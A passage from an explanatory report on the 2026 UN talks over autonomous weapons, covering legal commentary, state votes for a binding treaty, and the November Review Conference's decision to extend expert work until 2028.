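According to a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the experts' final report does little more than restate existing law. If that is right, making the agreed elements binding would change little for either opponents or supporters. The more important disagreement is then about rules that existing law does not contain, such as the ICRC's two additions. For unseen inputs, the case for new rules is strongest for additions of this kind, because existing law forbids an attack that a reasonable commander would know to be too uncertain but leaves that judgement to each commander. A ban on attacking some types of target would apply even if the commander had misjudged the uncertainty.

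### The votes and the November conference

By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 parties. In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, where UN members deal with disarmament before the full Assembly votes, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, said 163 states supported that call.

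A majority of states cannot adopt a decision under the Convention. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

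The parties agreed instead on two more years of work. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Austria warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. The new mandate goes somewhat further than discussion, because the experts must now work on an instrument. But it runs until 2028, and any resulting protocol will again need the consent of every party, including the states that opposed negotiations in November.
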